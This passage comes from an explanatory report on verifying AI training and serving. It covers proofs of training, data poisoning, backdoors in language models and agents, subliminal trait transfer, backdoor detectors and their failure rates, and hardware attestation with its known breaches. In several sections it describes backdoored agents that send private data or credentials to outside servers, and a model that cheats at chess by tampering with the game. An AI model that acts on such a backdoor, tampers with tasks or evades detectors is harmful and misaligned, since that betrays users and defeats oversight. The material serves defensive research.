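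The benefit therefore depends on the kind of cheating. For the same 90% chance of selecting an altered step, guided sampling cut the audit time on a smaller model by 49% and 67% in two settings with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% when the skipped updates fell outside the unusual group. A real audit may save less time, because the researchers knew which steps they had altered when they chose the number of checks, and an auditor wouldn't.

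ReplayAudit lets the auditor see the weights and the data, which a company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model would refuse. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, which is designed for such cases. A large model and its training state may not fit in protected hardware, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks of a few layers over a few steps. During training, the provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the client their digests. The client later picks some blocks, and protected hardware at the provider reruns them and reports only whether the results match.

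AFTUNE uses protected areas on ordinary processors, which are widely available, so the GPUs that do the training don't need protection. But it compares results within a rounding tolerance, which again leaves some room for tampering.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In a proof of training, the developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights. A commitment fixes the contents, as a digest does, but also hides them. The developer then expresses each training step as a set of equations and proves that the committed data and weights satisfy them. The verifier can check this proof without repeating any training or relying on a sample.

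The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries state from step to step. A separate proof for every step would also make the total proof very long. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a system called Kaizen avoids this growth by making each proof cover both the current step and the validity of the previous proof, so the final proof stays the same size however long training lasts.

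The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures in the first four rows below, and the last row comes from *zkDL* (2023). The teams used different hardware, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| System | What it trained | Weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | A simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
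| Confidential-DPproof | A simple statistical model | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZkAudit | An image-recognition network | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | An image-recognition network | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| zkDL | An eight-layer network | 10 million | Under 1 second per step |

Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 training run lasted 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's rate, a proof for that many steps would take about 184 days, and the GPT-2 model has 12 times as many weights as Kaizen's network. zkDL is far faster on a network of similar size to Kaizen's, partly because image-recognition networks like Kaizen's reuse each weight many times. But a network with 10 million weights is less than a hundredth the size of a small modern language model.

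Checking a proof usually takes well under a second, but it can take almost as long as repeating the computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that VeriML, an older system, took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation on a small image network and 1.2 seconds to verify it. The computation itself normally took 1.5 seconds.

Proofs for language models have concentrated on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The preprint *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, or about 5 to 9 hours for 1,000 steps. It also reports that the simplified arithmetic the proof needs increased the model's perplexity by 2 to 3%. But in March 2026 Jin and colleagues called zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive for large models, and in October Liang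 and colleagues called it impractical to prove every training step at that scale.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove a finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the model, an auditor chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the score without revealing the weights. By adding up timings of the separate operations, they estimate that proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights would take 131 seconds. Because the proof doesn't cover training, the time it takes doesn't depend on how long training lasted, and two models with quite different histories could earn the same score. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the result as a guarantee of safety or provenance.

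### What each route shows about the data

| Evidence | This data was used | No other data was used | The data was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record alone | The signer's word | The signer's word | No |
| Record from protected hardware | Yes, if the protection covers the whole run | Yes, if the measured code reads only the listed files | No |
| Sampled re-runs and memorisation tests | Strong evidence | Evidence against large additions, but small ones can escape | No |
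| Proof of training | Yes | Yes | No |

Even the strongest evidence that a training run used no other data covers only the training after its starting weights. A perfect proof of the insurance company's fine-tuning wouldn't cover the web text that Heron's developer used years earlier. To cover that text too, the client would need equally good evidence for Heron's own training, and no proof system in the table comes near that scale.

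Somebody has to examine the data to judge whether it was good, though cryptography can help when the data is private. With ZkAudit, an auditor can request a calculation on the committed dataset, such as the number of documents from a list of banned websites, and get a proof that the result is correct. Akgül and colleagues' system can prove that training respected a quota for each type of source. Both depend on knowing what to look for, and a quota also depends on correct labels.

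Xia and colleagues explicitly leave harmful data out of scope. If the insurance company supplies a poisoned dataset and the provider trains on it exactly as agreed, every replayed step will match.

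## Poisoned training data and backdoors in models with correct records

Heron's developer could sign the weights, publish a true record of the training and still release a model with a backdoor. The developer might not know about the backdoor if somebody planted harmful documents on the web before the developer collected its training text.

### How few documents an attack needs

Researchers used to measure this threat by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. Even 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set is 260 million tokens, so large models looked hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the share matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. Training on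 these documents made a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

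The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour in fairly small models. Souly and colleagues say they studied a narrow set of backdoors and don't know whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

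### What a dataset's digest leaves open

A digest of Heron's training set fixes exactly which documents the developer used, but it doesn't show whether any of them are harmful. If the poisoned pages were in the set when the developer computed the digest, the digest covers them too.

Nobody can read the whole set to find out. If all 260 billion tokens were in documents as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens each, the set would contain 155 million documents. By the sampling formula used earlier for quantized files, a reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones, and would then have to recognise it.

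Automatic filters can scan a whole dataset but still miss poisoned examples if they check for the wrong signs. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies poisoned training data advertised as improving a model's benchmark scores. One common filter rejects text that a small language model predicts poorly. At a setting that rejects up to 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others. The poisoned text was typically easier to predict than the clean text, so the filter mostly flagged harmless examples.

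### Backdoors in agents

A backdoor can make an agent take harmful actions, not just produce gibberish. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents on recordings of customer-service tasks and web browsing, some of which taught the agent to send private data to an outside server after a trigger. In the customer-service setting, 100 poisoned recordings among 4,000 were enough for the agent to leak data in 97% of triggered tests. Forty had no effect, and 80 caused a leak about 1% of the time. The poisoned agents completed their tasks about as often as clean ones, so ordinary performance tests did not reveal the backdoor.

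A company can also inherit such a backdoor even if its own data is clean. When the researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, the models still leaked data in more than 90% of triggered customer-service tests and all triggered web tests. However, the data used to poison these models was 25% or 50% poisoned, far more than a hidden attack would normally achieve, so clean fine-tuning might remove a weaker backdoor sooner.

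Reinforcement learning on a model trained on 5% poisoned data raised the share of tasks completed from 35% to 45% but left the leak rate at almost 100%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, which the agent could do while leaking data.

Developers often let a strong agent explore websites and tools, then train a smaller one on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those sites or tools can plant instructions that the strong agent obeys. The developer's record of the data would be accurate, because its own agent did take those actions. After training on such recordings, the smaller agent obeyed the planted instructions in 100% of customer-service tests, up from 17%, and in 92% of web tests, up from 41%.

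### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In these attacks a careful reader could at least in principle find the harmful examples. Subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears to have nothing to do with it, removes even that possibility. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
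2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed a backdoor from a teacher model to a student through number sequences. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. Its sequences contained no names and no French, but the student trained on them answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a female name and for none with a male name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens,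 which carry more information than the numbers alone. A version of the backdoor experiment that trained the student on the numbers alone used 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

The teacher and student in these experiments started from the same base model. A short calculation shows why that helps. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, J a table of how the outputs respond to small changes in the shared starting weights, and η the size of a training step. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, then approximately:

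```
teacher's outputs − student's outputs  =  Jδ
student's first training step          =  ηJᵀJδ
overlap of that step with δ            =  η|Jδ|²  ≥  0
```

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the prompts are about, so imitating the teacher on number lists tends to move the student towards the weights that produced the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap could be negative.

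Most experiments suggest that a shared base model matters for passing a trait from teacher to student, but they differ on whether it is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) detected transfer between small models that shared neither starting weights nor the order of their training data. Among the runs that beat every control, the median gain was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when teacher and student were the same model.

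Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on, and it usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt changed. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights, but only in a model with 160 million weights. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to attack a model, but a developer can't rule it out by inspecting the data. A training record should name the model that generated any synthetic data and the base model it was built from.

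### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testing a finished model cannot always make up for not knowing what its data contains. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

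They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every test that runs in a practical amount of time:

```
| P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) |
```

is negligible, meaning that the test does essentially no better than guessing. They prove two kinds of result:

| | Tester can only query the model | Tester can inspect everything |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types of classifier built on random features |
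| What the trainer alters | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| What the proof assumes | Nobody can forge a digital signature | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in networks are too hard to solve |

In the first case, the altered model checks whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature, and changes its answer if they do. Without the signing key, a tester cannot practically find even one input for which the altered and original models give different answers.

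The second result is more troubling for training records, because the trainer uses the agreed data and runs the agreed algorithm. Disclosing the random numbers in the record wouldn't help, since they look random to any practical test. Someone other than the trainer has to choose them, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the client could do so. Choi and colleagues' rule for computing the seed from the training data would also remove most of the trainer's choice.

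Neither theorem shows that deployed language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that anyone could plant one in them. The first theorem covers any classifier, but it does not guarantee that the signature check would stay hidden from someone who examined the weights. The second covers models with one layer of random features that training does not change, whereas a language model has dozens of layers and training changes nearly all of its weights.

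*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more hopeful theorem about poisoned data. It applies to an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the backdoor. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theorem.

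The theorem doesn't specify how a defender would get the examples. Kaneko expects them to come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident, so a buyer inspecting a new model would usually have none. The theorem also doesn't cover an insider who writes a backdoor directly into the weights.

### Sleeper agents and detection in 2026

In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, published in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors and then put them through safety training. The backdoors survived, and Souly and colleagues note that they were more likely to survive in larger models. Later work has qualified this result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised form of training that is better at removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown. It also cites detectors that use a model's internal activity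 to identify when a backdoored model is about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. An attacker who knew about such a detector could train a model to evade it.

Finding an unknown trigger is harder. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that looks for traces of poisoned examples a model has memorised, then tests recurring phrases as possible triggers. It was tested on models with up to 14 billion weights and works mainly when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. This was a difficult case for the scanner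 because the trigger was not a fixed phrase.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, which compares methods of detecting backdoors. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimisation never found one. Instead they found jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its rules whether or not it has a backdoor. A simpler method tried about 24,000 candidate words and phrases and found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. An auditor would have to guess it, and a pool of that size gives 576 million two-word combinations alone.

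Other detectors look only for signs that a backdoor exists. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed the weights, and *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as prompts. The table gives error rates for both methods and for two defences that Boisvert and colleagues tested. "Guardrails" here are models that screen text for harmful content.

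| Method | What it caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in fine-tuned weights | Every backdoored model tested | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Feeding answers back | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds on clean models |
| Monitor based on changes in weights | All triggered tasks | 97% of harmless customer-service tasks, 100% of harmless web tasks |
| Guardrails screening directly poisoned recordings | 0% to 7.8% of poisoned samples | 0.06% to 51.8% of clean samples |

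The first row looks best, but its false-alarm rate comes from only six clean models, so the true rate could be as high as 39%. In the second row, a tester would need about 140 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a trigger, assuming rounds are independent and all models are alike. Over those rounds, a clean model would have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. The monitor in the third row failed because the researchers had calibrated it on harmless tasks that differed from the ones it was later used on, and a company might easily do the same.

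When backdoors are rare, most of the models that a detector flags can be clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches every backdoor but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It would flag about 51 models in every 1,000, and 50 of those would be clean. A detector can also fail on a kind of backdoor that its designers didn't anticipate, as one did in a test in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), so a clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

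### What a gateway can and cannot do

A backdoored model answers normally until its trigger appears, so until then a gateway's filters have nothing to find. The trigger may be an ordinary phrase, a date or a style of writing, so there is no reason for the gateway to block it. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, two guardrails that inspected what the agent read and did made little difference. The leak rate in customer-service tests stayed at 100% with either one. In web tests, it was 92% without a guardrail, 85% with one and 93% with the other.

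Filters built to recognise triggers also raise false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write by filling in blanks, reports false alarms on 5.2% to 7.6% of harmless prompts. At those rates, a gateway handling 10,000 harmless requests a day would raise 520 to 760 false alarms daily.

A gateway can do more to limit what a backdoor does once triggered. Without knowing the trigger, it can refuse tool calls that aren't on an approved list, hold risky ones until a person approves them, and block calls that name an unknown outside address. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites an agent that behaved normally until a chosen year, then responded to at least 99.6% of triggered requests by adding a tool call that stole credentials. The agent's visible answers never mentioned the added call, but monitoring its tool calls could reveal it.

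An attacker can still do harm within these limits. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent without access to outside addresses could delete data, change permissions or send private information through an approved email tool. A backdoor might also do harm through text alone, such as a biased recommendation on an insurance claim, which gives the gateway no tool call to refuse. If the trigger is a single phrase, the gateway can block it once investigators know what it is. Kaneko notes that if the backdoor responds to a broader rule, such as a style of writing, an attacker can produce a new trigger for every one the defender blocks.

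### Using records after a discovery

Souly and colleagues observe that the defender has one advantage, which is that the attacker chooses the poisoned documents first and the defender can inspect the dataset and the model afterwards. The defender can inspect the dataset only if somebody has kept it and can show that it is the one the developer used. Hughes and colleagues assume that an auditor has no training data, because the attacker may have deleted it or the developer may never have released it. A digest can confirm that a surviving copy is the original dataset, but it can't restore a deleted one.

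Suppose that a researcher finds a poisoned web page two years after Heron's release. With complete records, an investigator could follow it to the insurance assistant, as in this example with stand-in digests:

```
poisoned page                                   a665a459...
  listed in:       Heron training set
  used to train:   heron.safetensors            5e884898...
  fine-tuned into: heron-claims.safetensors     185f8db3...
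  converted to:    heron-claims-4bit.gguf       2cf24dba...
  installed in:    claims assistant
```

The first step requires a digest of each document. With only one digest for the whole training set, the investigator would need a copy of the set to find out whether the page was in it. A copy of the page that differed by even one character would have a different digest, so the developer should also search the text. The later steps use the training attestations, the conversion record and the AI-BOM, without which a company might never learn that its model descends from Heron.

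Records would be even more useful if the harm came through subliminal learning. Investigators who discovered a backdoor in a teacher model couldn't find its students by searching their training data, because the data would look like ordinary numbers or text. They could find the students using a record of which model generated each dataset.

A model on the resulting list may be harmless, since later training may have removed the backdoor, but its owner now knows what to test for. Investigators who have the trigger can try it on every listed model, and those with enough examples can use Kaneko's approach to reconstruct a more complicated rule. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that, for known triggers in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, internal features distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Meanwhile, the owner can withdraw the model or restrict its tools.

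The signatures also show who is accountable for each step. If a data supplier signed a claim that it had screened the documents, customers can ask how, and why it missed the poisoned ones. If the supplier can show that the page wasn't in the set it delivered, customers can question whoever handled the data next. The records probably won't identify the person who posted the page, because that person never signed anything.

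## Hardware attestation of model serving and of safety tests

The records that trace a poisoned web page to the claims assistant end at a file that the insurance company installed itself. If the company instead reaches the assistant through a provider, the records don't show which file the provider's server has loaded. Statistical tests can only estimate this from the assistant's answers. Hardware attestation can give more direct evidence if it covers the graphics processor and the weights as well as the serving software.

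### Extending the protected area to the GPU

AEGIS protects a small relay program on an ordinary processor. A large language model also needs GPUs, so the protected area has to include them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs. The Intel processors run the serving software in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's operator cannot read. The GPUs start in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts traffic between the processors and the GPUs and among the GPUs. Each processor and GPU signs a statement about its own state.

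With this hardware, a provider could prove which model answered as follows:

1. The processor measures the serving software as it starts.
2. The serving software checks the GPU's signed statement and opens an encrypted connection to it.
3. It loads the weights and computes their digest.
4. It creates a key for the client's connection and obtains a quote that contains the measurement, the weights' digest, the new key and the client's nonce.
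5. The client checks both hardware statements and compares the weights' digest with one the model's developer has signed. Only then does it encrypt a prompt to the new key.

As in AEGIS, the key in the quote ties the client's connection to the measured machine.

The protection doesn't have to slow a model much. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran models on the same server with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With badly configured software, the loss was 30% to 40%, often because the software sent the GPU many small commands, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In one test with 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection, but only 4% longer when the software recorded the commands once and replayed them as a group.

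The study did not test the security itself or measure a model spread over several servers.

### Why measured code does not identify the weights

NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a software image that contains the inference server, its supporting software and little else. Any change to the server or its drivers changes the measurement. But the weights can stay in encrypted storage outside the protected machine until the server loads them, so the same program could load different models on different days:

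| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the serving code | ba7816bf... | ba7816bf... |
| Model loaded | Heron | A smaller model |
| Quote verifies? | Yes | Yes |

Both quotes are genuine, but neither identifies the model. To fix this, the provider can include the weights in the measured image, write the expected digest into the measured code, or have the code compute the digest when it loads the weights and add it to the quote. In the last two cases, the client must also know that the code computes the digest correctly and runs the same copy of the weights that it checked.

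A digest is useful even for a closed model. A customer can't inspect GPT-6 Astra's weights, but if OpenAI signed a digest for that name, the customer could check that every server used the same weights. The customer would still have to trust OpenAI that the digest belongs to Astra.

### Private Cloud Compute and the Weight Custody Manifest

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests to Apple Intelligence that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Before sending anything, the user's device checks the server's attestation and accepts only software that Apple has published for inspection. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, calls Apple's system the current state of the art.

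The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, protects the model's owner instead. Suppose that Heron's developer also has a secret model, which a bank wants to run on its own servers. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, with a manifest that identifies them and lists the conditions for unlocking them. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by an OPAQUE executive, describes the exchange:

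1. The bank's serving software asks a key broker for a single-use challenge.
2. It returns attestation evidence tied to the challenge and to a temporary key of its own.
3. The broker compares the evidence with the manifest, which the developer and the broker's operator have both signed.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that machine can read it.

The software must also renew its permission at set intervals, or stop serving and erase the key.

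| | Private Cloud Compute | Weight Custody Manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the proof | The user's device | The key broker, acting under the developer's policy |
| What it establishes | The server runs software that Apple has published | The server runs software that the developer has approved |
| What happens if the check fails | The device sends no request | The broker releases no key |
| What the user learns about the weights | Their identity, only if the attestation covers them | Nothing, unless the server also gives the user a quote |
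| Status in late 2026 | In use | Developer preview |

Each system depends on what the accepted software does. The Agentic AI Foundation article warns that an approved program that can export weights can still do so after attestation.

The public evidence for WCM is also limited. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers. But the public demonstration uses invented hardware evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip cryptographic verification of GPUs, so a developer would need to test the actual machine before trusting it with valuable weights.

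### What the major laboratories offer

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed AWS, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September 2026. None of them let model API customers verify that a model ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and none issued a certificate tying each answer to particular weights. Ansari attributes the lack of TEE verification to product decisions rather than missing technology, because AWS and Google already sold protected virtual machines.

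Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs both reasoning and tool calls. These signatures let each company's own API recognise the material when a customer sends it back in a later request. They don't prove to an outsider which weights produced an answer.

OpenAI has since begun to test attested serving. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of business customers can now have their prompts processed in attested hardware, where OpenAI cannot read them. Sam Altman announced the test on 25 November. The Russian article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) describes it as a closed alpha with no date for a wider launch. Both present the service as protection for customers' data. A customer who wants proof of the model's identity would need to check whether the attestation includes a digest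 of the weights.

The same article reports that Anthropic has a beta version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for misuse while customers keep their own data. This service is different from attested inference, on which Anthropic has published a white paper. *OpenPcc* describes the white paper as a high-level overview without a system that others could deploy.

Google runs a protected service called Private AI Compute. *OpenPcc* considers the service's security hard to verify, because Google has released neither the source code nor the finished program for inspection. Meta has a similar service for WhatsApp, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Cohere, a smaller developer, added protected serving to its Model Vault product in September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving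 software so auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak data.

### Breaches at providers that use TEEs

Several smaller providers already sell attested inference, and their recent failures show how much it depends on the surrounding software. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how an attacker breached Phala through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. The affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. Miller argues that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

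At NEAR AI, the weakness was inside the TEE. The company had set no password on the administrative controls of SGLang, the open-source program it used to serve models. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker reached those controls through a second flaw and ran malicious code. A measurement describes the software at launch, so it would not reveal code added later. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August, but they did not find the two flaws that made the attack possible.

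A gateway can also weaken the protection. If a client encrypts a prompt to the protected machine, a gateway can forward it but cannot read it. Venice, a reseller, offered this kind of encryption, but its server handled the key used to encrypt the answer. Anyone who controlled that server could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed the problem.

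A company that wants its gateway to keep logging and filtering prompts can let the gateway check the quote and encrypt the traffic itself. The gateway will then hold the plaintext, so the company has to secure the gateway as carefully as the application.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these smaller services, which a security company carried out in 2025.

### Attacks on the hardware

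Even if the software is sound, the client relies on the chip to keep its signing key secret. Help Net Security points out that a client cannot tell from a valid signature whether it was made with an authorised key or one that an attacker has extracted.

In TEE.fail, published in October 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD machines, including an Intel key used for attestation. An attacker with that key could present an unprotected machine as a protected one. The researchers needed physical access to a server and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

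BadRAM, an earlier attack on AMD's protection, typically required brief access to a server's memory modules and let altered software pass attestation. AMD responded with a firmware update. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) notes that because the measurement covers the TEE's software image, clients can stop accepting an image after a vulnerability such as BadRAM is discovered.

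These attacks matter most when the client doesn't trust the provider, because a provider that owns its servers can physically open them. A provider that rents servers from a large cloud company probably can't, but the client must then trust the cloud company's staff and building security as well as the chip.

### Signed outputs in an IETF draft

A quote convinces the client during a connection, but the client may also want evidence to show an auditor months later. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, the draft that also asks for a digest of the conversion tool, proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer. The training record combines the documents' digests in a Merkle tree, so a developer can prove that one document was in the training set without revealing the others. A deployment record then ties a signing key to the digest of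 the weights on a particular service, and that key signs every answer:

```
answer:        9f86d081...
request:       5feceb66...    optional
weights:       2cf24dba...
deployment:    claims-east-001
also signed:   time, nonce, sequence number
signature:     this deployment's key
```

If the signature covers the request's digest, a relay can't attach the answer to another question. When the answer is streamed, the signature arrives at the end, although the service may also sign parts along the way.

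The draft's deployment record can include a hardware quote, but its instructions for checking the chain don't require the client to verify it. They also don't require the quote to cover the signing key and the weights' digest. A provider could therefore write Heron's digest in the record, load a smaller model, sign its answers and still pass every listed check. The signed answer also has no fields for sampling settings, adapters or filters.

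The draft is one person's proposal and was due to expire on 2 October 2026. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a rival format that ties the model's identity, the input and the output to information about the platform's attestation. The next version of AIR, also an IETF draft, defines measurements only for AWS Nitro and Intel's protected machines. It states that a receipt does not replace checking the platform's own attestation.

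### Running a safety test inside a TEE

The same hardware can prove that a particular model received a particular score. Normally the developer has to give an auditor access to its weights, or the auditor has to give the developer the test questions. The developer could then train the model on those questions. Schnabl and colleagues let both sides keep their secrets:

1. A TEE starts from a published software image and proves this to the developer and the auditor.
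2. The developer sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the test program from interfering with the rest of the system.
4. It publishes one overall score, with a signed statement linking the score to the digests of the model and the test.
5. When the provider later serves the model, another TEE refuses to start if the weights don't match the digest in that statement.

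The signature has to cover the score as well as the two digests, or somebody could replace the score afterwards. The paper's text includes the score among the signed values, but its pseudocode for the test leaves it out.

The researchers tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, quantised to 4 bits so that it would fit in an AWS Nitro Enclave. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The table compares the results with those from the same 4-bit model on an unprotected processor and from a 16-bit version on a GPU.

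| | Protected processor | Unprotected processor | Unprotected GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity to reference (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The protected run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the run on the unprotected processor. Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model without a GPU. Asad and Grunseid's later measurements suggest that a test on protected GPUs could cost little more than one on unprotected GPUs, though they did not run an audit.

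Schnabl and colleagues also propose testing a quantized model and serving the full-precision one. A TEE can prove that the quantized model was made from the full-precision one, but the two may score differently. In Schnabl and colleagues' results, they differ by 7.5 percentage points on knowledge questions. *Mind the Gap* demonstrated much larger differences in models deliberately prepared to produce them.

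Ansari found that AWS, Google and OpenAI all offered commercial tools that report evaluation results, but none of the tools signed the results cryptographically.

### When the tested digest matches the served one

Suppose that an auditor tests the quantized Heron and the insurance company's provider later serves it. The two signed statements might look like this in simplified form:

```
TEST
weights:        2cf24dba...
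test:           d4735e3a...
score:          12 toxic responses to 500 prompts
signature:      testing machine

SERVICE
weights:        2cf24dba...
serving code:   ba7816bf...
client key:     4e074085...
signature:      serving machine
```

The matching digest shows that the provider loaded the tested weights, but the insurance assistant consists of more than its weights. In the table below, the middle column lists the conditions of Schnabl and colleagues' toxicity test, and the last column shows how the assistant might differ.

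| | During the test | In the insurance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A request to be a helpful assistant | Detailed rules for handling claims |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3, at most 256 tokens | Temperature 1, much longer answers |
| Tools | None | Access to customer records and email |
| Adapter | None | A LoRA add-on trained on company letters |
| Filters | None | A filter that removes some answers |

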